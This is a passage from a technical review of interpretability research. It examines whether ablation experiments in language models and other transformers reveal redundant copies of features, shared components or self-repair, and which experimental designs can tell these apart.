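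Ranking components by Shapley value can also mislead. Suppose ten copies of one feature each add 1 to the score, while a single neuron adds 2 for another feature. The single neuron ranks above every copy. A researcher who prunes from the bottom of the list would delete all ten copies first, losing 10 points of score while keeping a neuron that adds only 2.

One could instead list every minimal set that is sufficient for the outcome, but the lists get long. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that in an 11–0 vote, treating every group of six voters as a cause would make each voter part of 252 causes. If a network had 20 equal copies of a feature and needed ten, there would be 184,756 sufficient groups of ten. When the copies are equal, it is much simpler to report how many there are and how many the model needs.

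### Two identical units with opposing weights

Copies have so far made single ablations look too weak, but they can also make them look too strong. One example is the construction by Casper and colleagues, in which two units have the same activation u and output weights (θ + b)/2 and (θ − b)/2.

Let θ be 6, b be 100 and u be 1. The output weights are then 53 and −47, and the two units together contribute 6 to the answer's score. Removing the first unit leaves −47, which puts the answer far below a rival with a score of 3. Removing the second leaves 53, which puts the answer much further ahead of the rival than before. Although each unit is redundant, removing either one changes the score by about eight or nine times as much as removing both, which lowers it by only 6.

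A large effect therefore does not show that a feature has a single carrier. Checking whether the single effects add up would not reveal the problem either. The first removal reduces performance by 53 and the second improves it by 47, a net reduction of 6, which is the same as the effect of removing both.

Pairs this extreme are probably rare in ordinary training. The squares of these two output weights sum to 5,018, compared with 18 for two weights of 3, so weight decay would strongly discourage them. Dropout would too, because losing either unit at random causes a huge error. The image classifiers that Casper and colleagues trained contained redundant units that were hard to prune, but this does not show that opposing weights were the reason.

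A milder imbalance is enough to hide copies. If three copies contribute 4, 1 and 1, removing the largest leaves 2, so the rival answer wins with 3. Removing both small ones leaves 4, so the answer does not change. The largest copy therefore looks like the only one, though all three respond to the feature. Such uneven contributions are plausible for ReLU neurons because weight decay penalises contributions that cancel, but not unequal contributions in the same direction, provided that larger copies have both larger input weights and larger output weights.

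### One, two and three features in Geneformer

In real networks, it is harder to tell whether components are copies. Mueller gives the example of two neurons, one detecting geographical terms and the other political terms, that both feed a neuron predicting country names. On a narrow set of prompts, the first two neurons could have almost the same effect, and either might be enough. On other prompts, only one would be active. An ablation on the narrow set would show overdetermination, even though the neurons carry different features that happen to be correlated.

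As of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He noted that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add, so each still has its own measurable effect.

Two studies from 2026 report redundancy in trained transformers. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, examined Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells rather than on text. Kendiukhov chose eight groups of three autoencoder latents, seven of them from the same biological pathway, such as cell division. In 200 cells, he set each latent to zero alone, then each pair, then all three, and measured the change in features at layer 17. His ratio for three features is

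R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|),

where each d is the size of a change in standard deviations. For one feature, the ratio is 1.0 by definition. It was 0.74 for pairs, in an earlier study by Kendiukhov, and 0.59 for the groups of three from one pathway. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed, with each feature carrying a redundant copy of the pathway's information.

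The three-copy example suggests otherwise. If the features could replace one another, removing one would do little and removing all three would do a lot, so the ratio would be above 1. If their effects added in the same direction, it would be exactly 1. If the network needed all three, it would be 1/3, because removing any one would already do all the damage. Ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 fit features that depend on each other better than interchangeable copies. Kendiukhov classifies ratios above 1, the pattern interchangeable copies would produce, as synergy and found them in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. For most groups, removing the third feature after the other two also had almost no further effect, whereas with interchangeable copies the last removal should matter most.

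Each group contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, which makes a chain likely. The three features may measure one signal as it passes through the layers, and deleting that signal at any point would remove it from everything later. In a pure chain, the ratio would be 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for groups of three, so the observed values would fit features that share only part of their effect.

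Unrelated features could also give ratios below 1. In an additive network, if one ablation raises a later feature and another lowers it, the combined change is smaller than the sum of the absolute changes. Standardizing the effects may also lower the ratio. Suppose d is the average change across cells divided by the standard deviation of those changes. If k features have equal effects that vary independently from cell to cell, ablating them together multiplies the average by k but the standard deviation by only √k, so the ratio is 1/√k, or 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for groups of three. These values are very close to Kendiukhov's, even though the effects in this calculation are additive.

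The eighth group mixed features for DNA repair and cell division, and its ratio was 0.56, slightly below the average for groups from a single pathway. If the ratio measured shared function, it should have been higher for features from different pathways, although one group is weak evidence and the two processes are related. The study shows that the ablations' effects overlap, but provides almost no support for true copies.

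### Copying heads late in training

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) has better evidence of components that can replace one another. Dong studied how Pythia language models copy repeated sequences, using checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different points in training. Copying typically depends on two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head records which token came before each token, and an induction head uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

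Shortly after copying appeared in the smallest model, two heads were individually necessary, one of each kind. In Dong's tests of such heads, removing one left a median of 5 percent of the copying ability, while removing a different head chosen at random left nearly all of it. This is close to the case in which the model needs every component. If two ablations, done separately, each remove 95 percent of an ability, their effects add up to 190 percent.

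At the final checkpoints of the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, removing any single head left copying accuracy at 0.95, the same as in the intact model. The smallest group of heads whose removal destroyed copying had grown from one or two in small models or early checkpoints to three in large models at late checkpoints. Dong concludes that the ability had spread over interchangeable copies, and recommends looking for a circuit's parts soon after it forms, while ablating single heads can still reveal them.

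The result shows that no single head is necessary for the answer, but that a few heads together are. However, Dong measured accuracy, which, like the winner in the three-copy example, can stay the same while the score falls. Each head may still add substantially to the correct token's score, with enough margin that the answer stays correct when one head is removed. Elsewhere in the study, where accuracy was stuck at 100 percent, Dong measured the margin by which the correct answer won. Measuring that margin at the final checkpoints would show whether the heads' contributions add or whether one head makes another superfluous.

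The size of the smallest destructive group does not give the number of copies either. If the heads contribute equally, a group of three means the model has two more heads than it needs, so it could have three heads and need one, or have ten and need eight. Copying also takes two steps, and the smallest group only has to disable the step with less backup, so the other step could have many more heads.

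The heads might also carry correlated features rather than the same one. Dong found that newly formed copying circuits worked only at the distances they had been trained on. A model trained on sequences that repeated every 128 tokens failed when they repeated every 64. A mature model could have several heads that specialise in different but overlapping ranges of distance. Any one of them might be expendable at a distance they all cover, but the model might depend on a single head at other distances. Ablating one head at a time and testing the model over a range of distances could reveal this. Some of the remaining heads might also have contributed little to copying before the ablation and done more only because another head was missing.

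## Whether self-repair shows spare copies

When researchers ablate one part of a language model, other parts often contribute more to the output. This self-repair may come from spare copies that take over from the missing part, but it can also happen without any copies. If another component normally counteracts the removed one, it does so less after the ablation, which restores part of the lost score.

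### Backup heads

Researchers first noticed self-repair in a simple language task, indirect-object identification. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small completes about 80 percent of such sentences correctly, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified the attention heads that do this. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others direct attention away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. "Negative name movers" lower the same name's score. "Backup name movers" normally do not copy the name, but start to when an experimenter removes the regular name movers.

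Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find these backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the three main name movers. When they used the effect of removing each head from the intact model, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). This rose to 94 percent when they used how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed.

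### The Hydra effect

A year after the first report, McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation between whole layers of a 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family. They tested the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They resample-ablated one layer at a time and compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation.

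In their examples, removing one attention layer made one later attention layer contribute much more to the original answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. The late feed-forward layers lowered the score of the top answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

The two responses together restored about 70 percent of the score lost to ablations in the middle of the network. Attention layers accounted for much of the response to early ablations, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from feed-forward layers that opposed the answer less. Compensation also followed the size of the loss most closely at layer 23, with 92 percent of the variance explained. The model's most predictable self-repair therefore involved almost no replacement of one attention layer by another.

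Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused self-repair, since it trains networks to work without some of their parts. But the Chinchilla model repairs itself and was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it. McGrath and colleagues found this puzzling, because protection against an ablation that never happens in normal use looks like a waste of parameters. They suggested that training might occasionally break components, which would have a similar effect to dropout, but they had no evidence for this.

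### Normalization and opposing neurons

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They took most of their measurements on the 2 percent of tokens where a head had the largest direct effect. They defined self-repair as the amount by which this direct effect exceeds the total effect of removing the head.

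Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose when Rushing and Nanda removed a head that had supported it. They concluded that a single explanation was unlikely and identified two partial causes.

The first is the normalization step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream and reduces the factor to S′. Everything that remains is then divided by a smaller number. If the head's direct effect was d, the correct token's logit changes by

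(S/S′ − 1) · logit − (S/S′) · d.

Suppose the logit is 15, d is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 percent change in length offsets more than half of the head's effect, even though no other component has changed its output.

On average, normalization made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent, which can turn random variation around zero into a positive average.

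The second cause is a small set of neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is removed. The last feed-forward layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and in more than 40 percent of cases the most helpful one made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect. Which neurons helped depended on the prompt. In the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens tested.

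### Copies and opponents

Neither of these causes involves copies, but they leave much of the self-repair unexplained. To see what could explain the rest, suppose that head A adds 3 to the answer's score and that one other component also affects that score. The table shows three possibilities.

| Explanation | Other component before ablation | Other component after ablation | Score before | Score after |
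|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dormant copy switches on | 0 | +2 | 3 | 2 |
| A running copy continues | +2 | +2 | 5 | 2 |
| An opponent has less to oppose | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The running copy may keep the answer correct, as in the earlier example of three copies and a rival. But its contribution does not change, so the score falls by the full 3 and there is no self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's sense. With the dormant copy or the opponent, the score falls by only 1, because that component's contribution rises by 2. An experimenter who records only this rise cannot tell whether the model has a copy.

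Comparing components' contributions before and after ablation can help distinguish opponents from dormant copies. The late feed-forward layers in the Chinchilla model and many of the neurons Rushing and Nanda studied had negative contributions that became less negative, which suggests they were opponents. The backup name movers look more like dormant copies. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads also copy names in ordinary text, so they are capable of the task. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the regular name movers receive, the backup heads copied names in the indirect-object task too.

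Self-repair may happen because the first suitable head performs the task and leaves a signal in the residual stream that it is done. If an ablation removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head performs the task instead. Rushing and Nanda present this as speculation and mention apparent exceptions. In their experience, previous-token and induction heads did not seem to self-repair. If that is right, the interchangeable copying heads that Dong found in mature Pythia models are probably active copies rather than dormant ones.

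However, a component's contributions before and after an ablation don't always show whether it is a spare copy. A component could support the answer by 2 through one route and oppose head A by 2 through another. It would then contribute 0 before the ablation and 2 afterwards, just as a dormant copy would if it switched on. Telling the two apart requires removing A's signal gradually.

### Turning a signal down by degrees

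Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu did this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026). Their main task was for a language model to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement had a matching false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons, the "core", that carried much of the judgement. Giving these neurons the values they had on the matching statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the correct answer.

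They then varied the core's signal in steps. If a core neuron has activation a on the current statement and a′ on the matching one, they set it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it takes the midpoint value, which does not distinguish true from false. At λ = −1 it takes the value for the opposite answer.

Ordinary ablations also set λ, but the experimenter does not choose the value. Suppose a neuron has activation 8 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Replacing its activation with the average of the two, 5, gives λ = 0. Replacing it with zero gives λ = −1.67, so zero ablation removes the signal that the statement is true and also gives later layers a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement would.

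At each λ, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other neurons and parts of attention heads contributed to the correct answer. They call these units "directions", because each writes along a fixed direction in the residual stream. To measure a direction's contribution E, they gave it the value it would have on the matching statement and recorded how far the correct answer's lead fell. They found that the contribution was approximately

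E = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how the direction responds to the core's signal. A direction with negative γ opposes the signal and is called a counterweight, while one with positive γ passes the signal on. The constant "own" is what the direction contributes at λ = 0, from information that does not come through the core.

One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has a slope of −1.16 and an own contribution of about −1.8. It therefore lowers the correct answer's lead by about 2.9 in the intact model, but by only about 1.8 when the core's signal is removed. In an ablation study, the difference of 1.16 would count as self-repair, but the neuron still lowers the correct answer's lead, so it is not a copy of the core.

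Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the core's signal and 16 supported it. In each model, directions whose input weights were better aligned with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these directions already oppose or support the core in the intact model, and that ablation only makes this visible.

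### What the straight line leaves open

The evidence for a gradual response is good, at least between λ = −1 and λ = 1. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at −1, 0 and 1, then measured the contributions at −0.5 and 0.5. The lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance at these new points, depending on the model. A sharp switch would not normally produce this pattern.

However, the response is not exactly a straight line. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new points better than a straight line did, and most responses levelled off beyond λ = −1. The 68 directions were counted because their slopes are reliably different from zero, which does not by itself show that their responses are straight.

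The choice of directions is a larger limitation. The researchers selected them because their output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The ratio of 52 to 16 therefore does not measure how common opposition is in a whole model, or how much of the model's self-repair these directions explain. All the main results also come from a single task, with the answer read at a single token.

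A negative slope does not rule out a copy either. One neuron in Mistral-7B has a slope of −0.093 and an own contribution of +0.095. According to its fitted line, it contributes almost nothing while the core works normally and supports the correct answer when the core's signal is gone. It behaves like a dormant copy, except that it responds gradually. Ahmad and colleagues classify neurons by slope, so they count it as a counterweight. But the own contribution determines whether any support for the answer remains after the ablation. It is positive for roughly a third of the 52 counterweights, though most of those contributions are tiny.

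In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal of two main name movers and measured the ten heads from the published circuit in the next two layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of these were backup name movers. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. The slopes of the seven backup name movers among the ten heads added up to only −0.32, and two of them were too small to distinguish from zero. In this test, weaker opposition from one head mattered more than the response of all the backups together.

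Ahmad and colleagues describe the backups' response as the release of a connection that was already active. That can be true even if the backups are copies. A head could find the name in the text by itself while the name movers' output partly suppresses it. Such a head would have a negative slope and could still replace the name movers. Rushing and Nanda's finding that backup heads copy names in other contexts makes this plausible. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their study does not exclude components that have almost no connection to the core at first and become active only after an ablation.

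Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's study. The two results are compatible because the low figure applies only to swapping a core neuron's value, which does not shorten the residual stream in the way that deleting a head's output often does.

### Same size, different data

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (March 2026) found in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* that self-repair can depend on the training data even when the network's size stays the same. This bears on whether self-repair comes from spare copies, because if it does, a natural guess is that it depends on how much room a network has.

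They trained small transformers, each with six layers of eight heads, on artificial sequences divided into 16 segments. In the hierarchical data, each sequence had a hidden overall state, like the topic of a document. This state influenced a second hidden state in each segment, and the last token of a segment depended on both. Earlier segments therefore provided separate evidence about the overall state. The flat data had the same segments and vocabulary but no overall state, so earlier segments did not help predict later ones.

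The researchers trained ten pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on each kind of data. They set one head at a time to zero and measured whether later layers then favoured the correct token more strongly than before. This compensation was substantial in the models trained on hierarchical data and close to zero in the others. At the end of training, the average difference within a pair was 1.82 times its standard deviation, which is a large effect. The difference remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

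When Rohweder and colleagues removed whole layers, the difference was weaker and was no longer significant after the correction. They suggest that removing a layer takes out several related heads, whose effects may partly cancel. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because removing a whole layer would also remove any copies within it.

They also trained two 17-million-parameter models, one on text from an artificial grammar with nested structure and one on text in which each token depended only on the few before it. Removing layers produced compensation only in the model trained on the grammar. This compensation was larger than in OLMo-1B, a language model trained on natural text.

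These results suggest that spare capacity alone is not enough to produce self-repair. The two kinds of small model had the same number of neurons and heads, but the models trained on flat data had less to represent. They probably had at least as much spare capacity, yet they showed almost no self-repair. Spare capacity might still be necessary. The researchers did not vary the size of the small models, so we do not know whether a narrower network trained on hierarchical data would still show self-repair.

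It is also unclear whether the hierarchical data produced copies. Different heads may have extracted evidence about the overall state from different segments. If one were removed, the others would still provide enough evidence to infer the state, even though each head carried a different feature. If another component normally counteracts the removed head, it would then have less to counteract, which would also raise the measured compensation, as it does in other ablation studies.

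Rohweder and colleagues argue mathematically that hierarchical data leads to self-repair, but they rely on the strong assumption that the removed unit's contribution is approximately zero on average, given the overall state and what the other units contribute. Such a unit was hardly helping on average, so the argument does not explain how other components restore part of a real loss.

### Same data, different sizes

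The Pythia models allow the opposite comparison, in which size varies and the data stay the same. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name in the indirect-object task. They divided the self-repair into three parts: weaker opposition from heads that normally suppress the answer, the net response of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and normalization.

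They first did this in GPT-2 XL. After they removed ten retrieval heads, self-repair restored 0.97 logits of the answer's lead over the other name. Weaker suppression by the known suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of this and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. So the suppressing heads were not the main source of repair. But the 0.51 also includes neurons that work against the answer less after the removal, so it doesn't measure how much copies contributed.

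In the Pythia models, self-repair became weaker with size. Gupta and colleagues compared ablations that directly removed 0.5 logits of the lead. The smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the largest restored about 0.12. This was partly because the smallest model had much more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2 in the largest.

That suppression may serve a purpose other than backup. In the four smaller models, the lead was higher in the middle of the network than at the output, so later layers reduced it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppressing heads develop to correct this overshoot, and that larger models need less correction. Measurements during training are consistent with this idea but do not prove it.

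The response of other attention heads, which could include dormant copies, also shrank. In a separate test with somewhat larger ablations, this response made up for about 80 percent of the loss that remained after weaker suppression in the smallest model, but only about 9 percent in the largest. If self-repair mainly reflected spare heads, and larger models had more of them, we would expect the opposite trend.

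But a larger model may not have more spare capacity, because it may use the extra room to learn more features. All six models also saw the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less training data per parameter. Copies that were already active before an ablation do not appear as self-repair, because their contributions stay the same afterward. In Dong's study, the larger Pythia models could still copy repeated sequences after any single head was removed. A larger model could have more such copies than a smaller one and still show less self-repair.

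## Experiments that distinguish sharing from copying

To tell sharing from copying, researchers have to remove components one at a time and together, and test more than one behaviour after each removal. The table shows the results for two components and two behaviours, X and Y. Under sharing, component 1 carries the features for both behaviours. Under copying, both components carry the feature for X, and either one is enough. In the last column, both components carry both features, and either one is enough.

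| Removed | Sharing | Copying | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | X and Y fail | No change | No change |
| Component 2 | No change | No change | No change |
| Components 1 and 2 | X and Y fail | X fails | X and Y fail |

Sharing shows up when removing one component affects many behaviours. A behaviour has copies if it survives the removal of any single component in a group but fails when the whole group is removed. A real model can show both, because it may have too few dimensions but more heads or layers than it needs. Several heads could then each carry the same mixture of features, and removing them one at a time would reveal neither the copying nor the sharing.

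A component that affects many behaviours may also carry a single feature that all of them depend on. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a way to test what a component carries. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an experimenter can replace the component's activation with its value from an Italian version of the prompt, which changes the language, or from "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark. If both replacements affect the output, the component carries information about both the language and the landmark.

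### Removing and restoring

Such experiments use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. To remove a component, the experimenter runs the clean prompt, swaps in the component's value from the corrupted prompt, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. To restore it, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt, swaps in its value from the clean prompt, and checks whether the behaviour returns.

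Removing one component at a time misses parallel copies. If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one has no effect, but restoring either after both have been removed brings the behaviour back. Restoring one component at a time misses steps that depend on each other, because a behaviour that needs both components doesn't return when only one is restored, even though removing either one breaks it.

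Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the second problem with an imaginary circuit, a set of connected components that together complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Removing either component breaks the completion. In a prompt without either word, restoring the neuron's output brings the completion back, but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

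Removing and restoring a component can also give different results when contributions add. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that deleting a component's contribution and inserting its value from another prompt measure different quantities, and that neither limits the other. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to a score on prompt B and +1 on prompt A, and the sign of the score decides the answer. Deleting one component on prompt B changes the score from −1 to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Replacing its contribution with the one from prompt A changes the score to +0.5, which flips the answer. An experimenter who records only the answer would think that one component is enough to determine it and that neither is necessary.

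In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small for important connections between components, once by removing connections and once by restoring them. They classified connections found only by removing as AND connections, which the behaviour needs together, and those found only by restoring as OR connections, any one of which is enough. Connections found by both methods contribute additively.

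To check these labels, they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but the way connections were classified almost guaranteed that result.

In the indirect-object task, OR connections almost always came from components with the same known function, as expected of copies. Additive connections contributed much more to the output than AND or OR connections. The labels are reliable only if the two searches select similar numbers of connections. If the removal search selects many more, it will include additive connections that the other search left out, and these will be mislabeled as AND connections.

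### Removing pairs and larger groups

Sometimes neither removing nor restoring one component changes the answer, as in the earlier example where the model needed any two of three copies. The experimenter then has to intervene on groups of components.

To test a pair of components, the experimenter removes both and compares the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. As with the Geneformer ratios, a joint effect larger than the sum suggests interchangeable copies, and a smaller one suggests steps in a chain. The pattern reverses when components are restored instead of removed, because one copy is enough to bring the behaviour back and a second adds little.

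Researchers do not always interpret the difference this way. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, removed attention heads and important feed-forward neurons separately and together. In the model AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 24 percent smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which the study describes as redundancy. A chain in which the heads feed the neurons would explain the result at least as well. The study cautions that this is a single measurement without replication.

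*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) compares removing single attention heads with removing them as a group, in models that process both images and text. These heads favour an answer based on general knowledge when that answer conflicts with the image. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5 percent of the answers that changed when all 21 such heads were removed did not change when any one of them was removed alone. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3 percent, and one head accounted for 60.3 percent of the group's effect.

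Even where the effect was spread over many heads, removing one head still lowered the knowledge-based answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The heads therefore added their contributions together, and none fully replaced another. They could be additive copies or provide different evidence for the same answer.

### Testing every subset

A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Yavuz did this for four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026).

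In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the other option by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' individual effects summed almost exactly to their combined effect, and zeroing them also reduced the lead on new questions. But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions left the lead almost unchanged, even when those questions had a different correct letter.

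The neurons' activations were nearly constant, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zero ablation alone would have made the neurons look like shared components behind ten different answers. The resampling result suggests instead that zeroing them removed a constant signal that later layers depended on. That signal could still represent something common to all the questions, such as the multiple-choice format, because swapping activations between questions would preserve it.

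The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then usually ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. Doing the same with random neurons never changed the answer.

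| Model | Answers changed by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that changed the answer | Changed answers with two non-overlapping subsets that were each enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Both copies and additive contributions can produce non-overlapping subsets of neurons that each change the answer when ablated. Suppose 12 neurons each add 1 to the correct answer's lead. If the lead is 5, ablating any six neurons changes the answer, and so does ablating the other six. If the lead is 7, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight overlap. Yavuz's results depended on the lead in a similar way. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz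 chose the 4-logit cutoff after looking at some of the data.

Purely additive effects do not explain every case. If effects added, two separate subsets that can each overcome the lead would have a combined effect of more than twice the lead. Among the seven questions used for all three models, at most three had a total effect that large in Gemma, yet five had such subsets. The subsets' effects therefore probably overlapped in at least two cases. Interchangeable copies would produce this overlap in an experiment that inserts a signal, but so would a later component that saturates.

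Yavuz also tested for sharing by measuring each group's effect on other questions. A group's effect was typically 1.5 to 1.9 times the lead on its own question, but only 0.1 to 0.2 times the lead on others. The groups were therefore fairly specific, at least among these questions. However, they were all selected using the measured or estimated effects of single neurons, so they could be missing neurons that matter only in combination.

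### The cost of larger groups

Each additional component doubles the number of subsets, so k components have 2^k. Twenty components have about a million subsets, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing only pairs of heads takes 10,296 runs per prompt, and testing triples takes 487,344.

A common shortcut is greedy search, which removes components one at a time and puts back those whose removal does too much damage. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares several versions. The most thorough repeats the process until no remaining component can be removed on its own, and the number of tests grows quadratically with the number of components. The number grows linearly for a single pass and only logarithmically for another method, but both give weaker guarantees.

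If either of two components is enough, greedy search discards the one it tests first and keeps the other, so it does not count copies. Another shortcut uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that when such methods are used to measure the effect of removal, they completely miss OR connections, where any one connection is enough. A small change to one connection has little effect while another is doing the same job.

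### Searching again

Because a search may keep only one of several copies, researchers can look for a second circuit after finding the first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this in GPT-2 small by penalising each new search for reusing connections from earlier circuits. For the indirect-object task, it found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each circuit always ranked the correct name above the incorrect one, even with every other connection set to zero.

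Removing either circuit lowered accuracy to about 46 percent, close to what guessing between two names would achieve. If the circuits were independent copies, removing one should have left the other working. Both circuits may need the 96 shared connections, or zeroing more than a thousand connections may disrupt the rest of the network. Removing only the 1,062 connections unique to the first circuit would help distinguish these explanations.

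Chen, Jin and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation that does not require copies. If the output is roughly a sum of many small contributions, very different selections of connections can produce almost the same total.

They then narrowed the connections common to many circuits down to three. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. The connections are successive steps along one path, so they are not parallel copies, although the results resemble what we would see if the model had three copies and needed two. Accuracy well below 50 percent also means the model tended to prefer the wrong name, so removing two connections did more than delete information.

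In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle tested whether models predict a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing after "The bridge was flooded by the". In each of four models (GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B), they found a circuit that reproduced at least 85 percent of the difference in the model's preferences between such sentences. They then deleted that circuit and searched again.

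Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 6 percent of this difference in every model, while removing other sets of 20 important connections left at least 58 percent. After Punzo and colleagues deleted the whole circuit, the best circuit they found in the rest of the network reproduced less than 0.05 percent. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best circuit they found reproduced 2 to 6 percent.

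This is good evidence against a compact backup circuit, but Punzo and colleagues note that it does not rule out redundancy spread over many connections. The design could also miss copies in later layers, because one of the highest-ranked connections leads from the input to the first feed-forward layer, and deleting it could disable every later component that depends on that layer. Keeping the early connections and deleting only the later ones would be a better test.

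### Many circuits, one mechanism

Searches may also find different circuits when the prompts change, and researchers could mistake these for separate mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with five Pythia models that copied repeated sequences. The sequences consisted of words from one of four frequency ranges or from a mixture of all four. They ran three searches per condition in each model and obtained 75 circuits. Two circuits from the same model shared, on average, between 37 and 79 percent of their combined connections, depending on the model.

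Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They started from the common core, the connections selected in all five conditions, and added those selected in only one condition. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as in the condition they came from. In the four larger models, connections selected in at least three conditions closed at least 99 percent of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit.

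They also checked that their method could detect when mechanisms are separate. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired only copying, and removing the feed-forward layers there impaired only recall. As expected, connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

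In the Pythia models, removing a circuit reduced copying accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44 percent in the other six, so no working copy of the whole mechanism remained. This result is compatible with Dong's finding of interchangeable heads in mature Pythia models, because removing a circuit also removes earlier steps that the other heads may depend on. Makou and colleagues conclude that circuit searches are unstable and that several minimal circuits can perform the same function. They do not claim to have shown that a model contains several independent pathways, which would require targeted removal of several circuits.

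Repeated searches are expensive too. Finding the circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, even though the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

### Training at several widths

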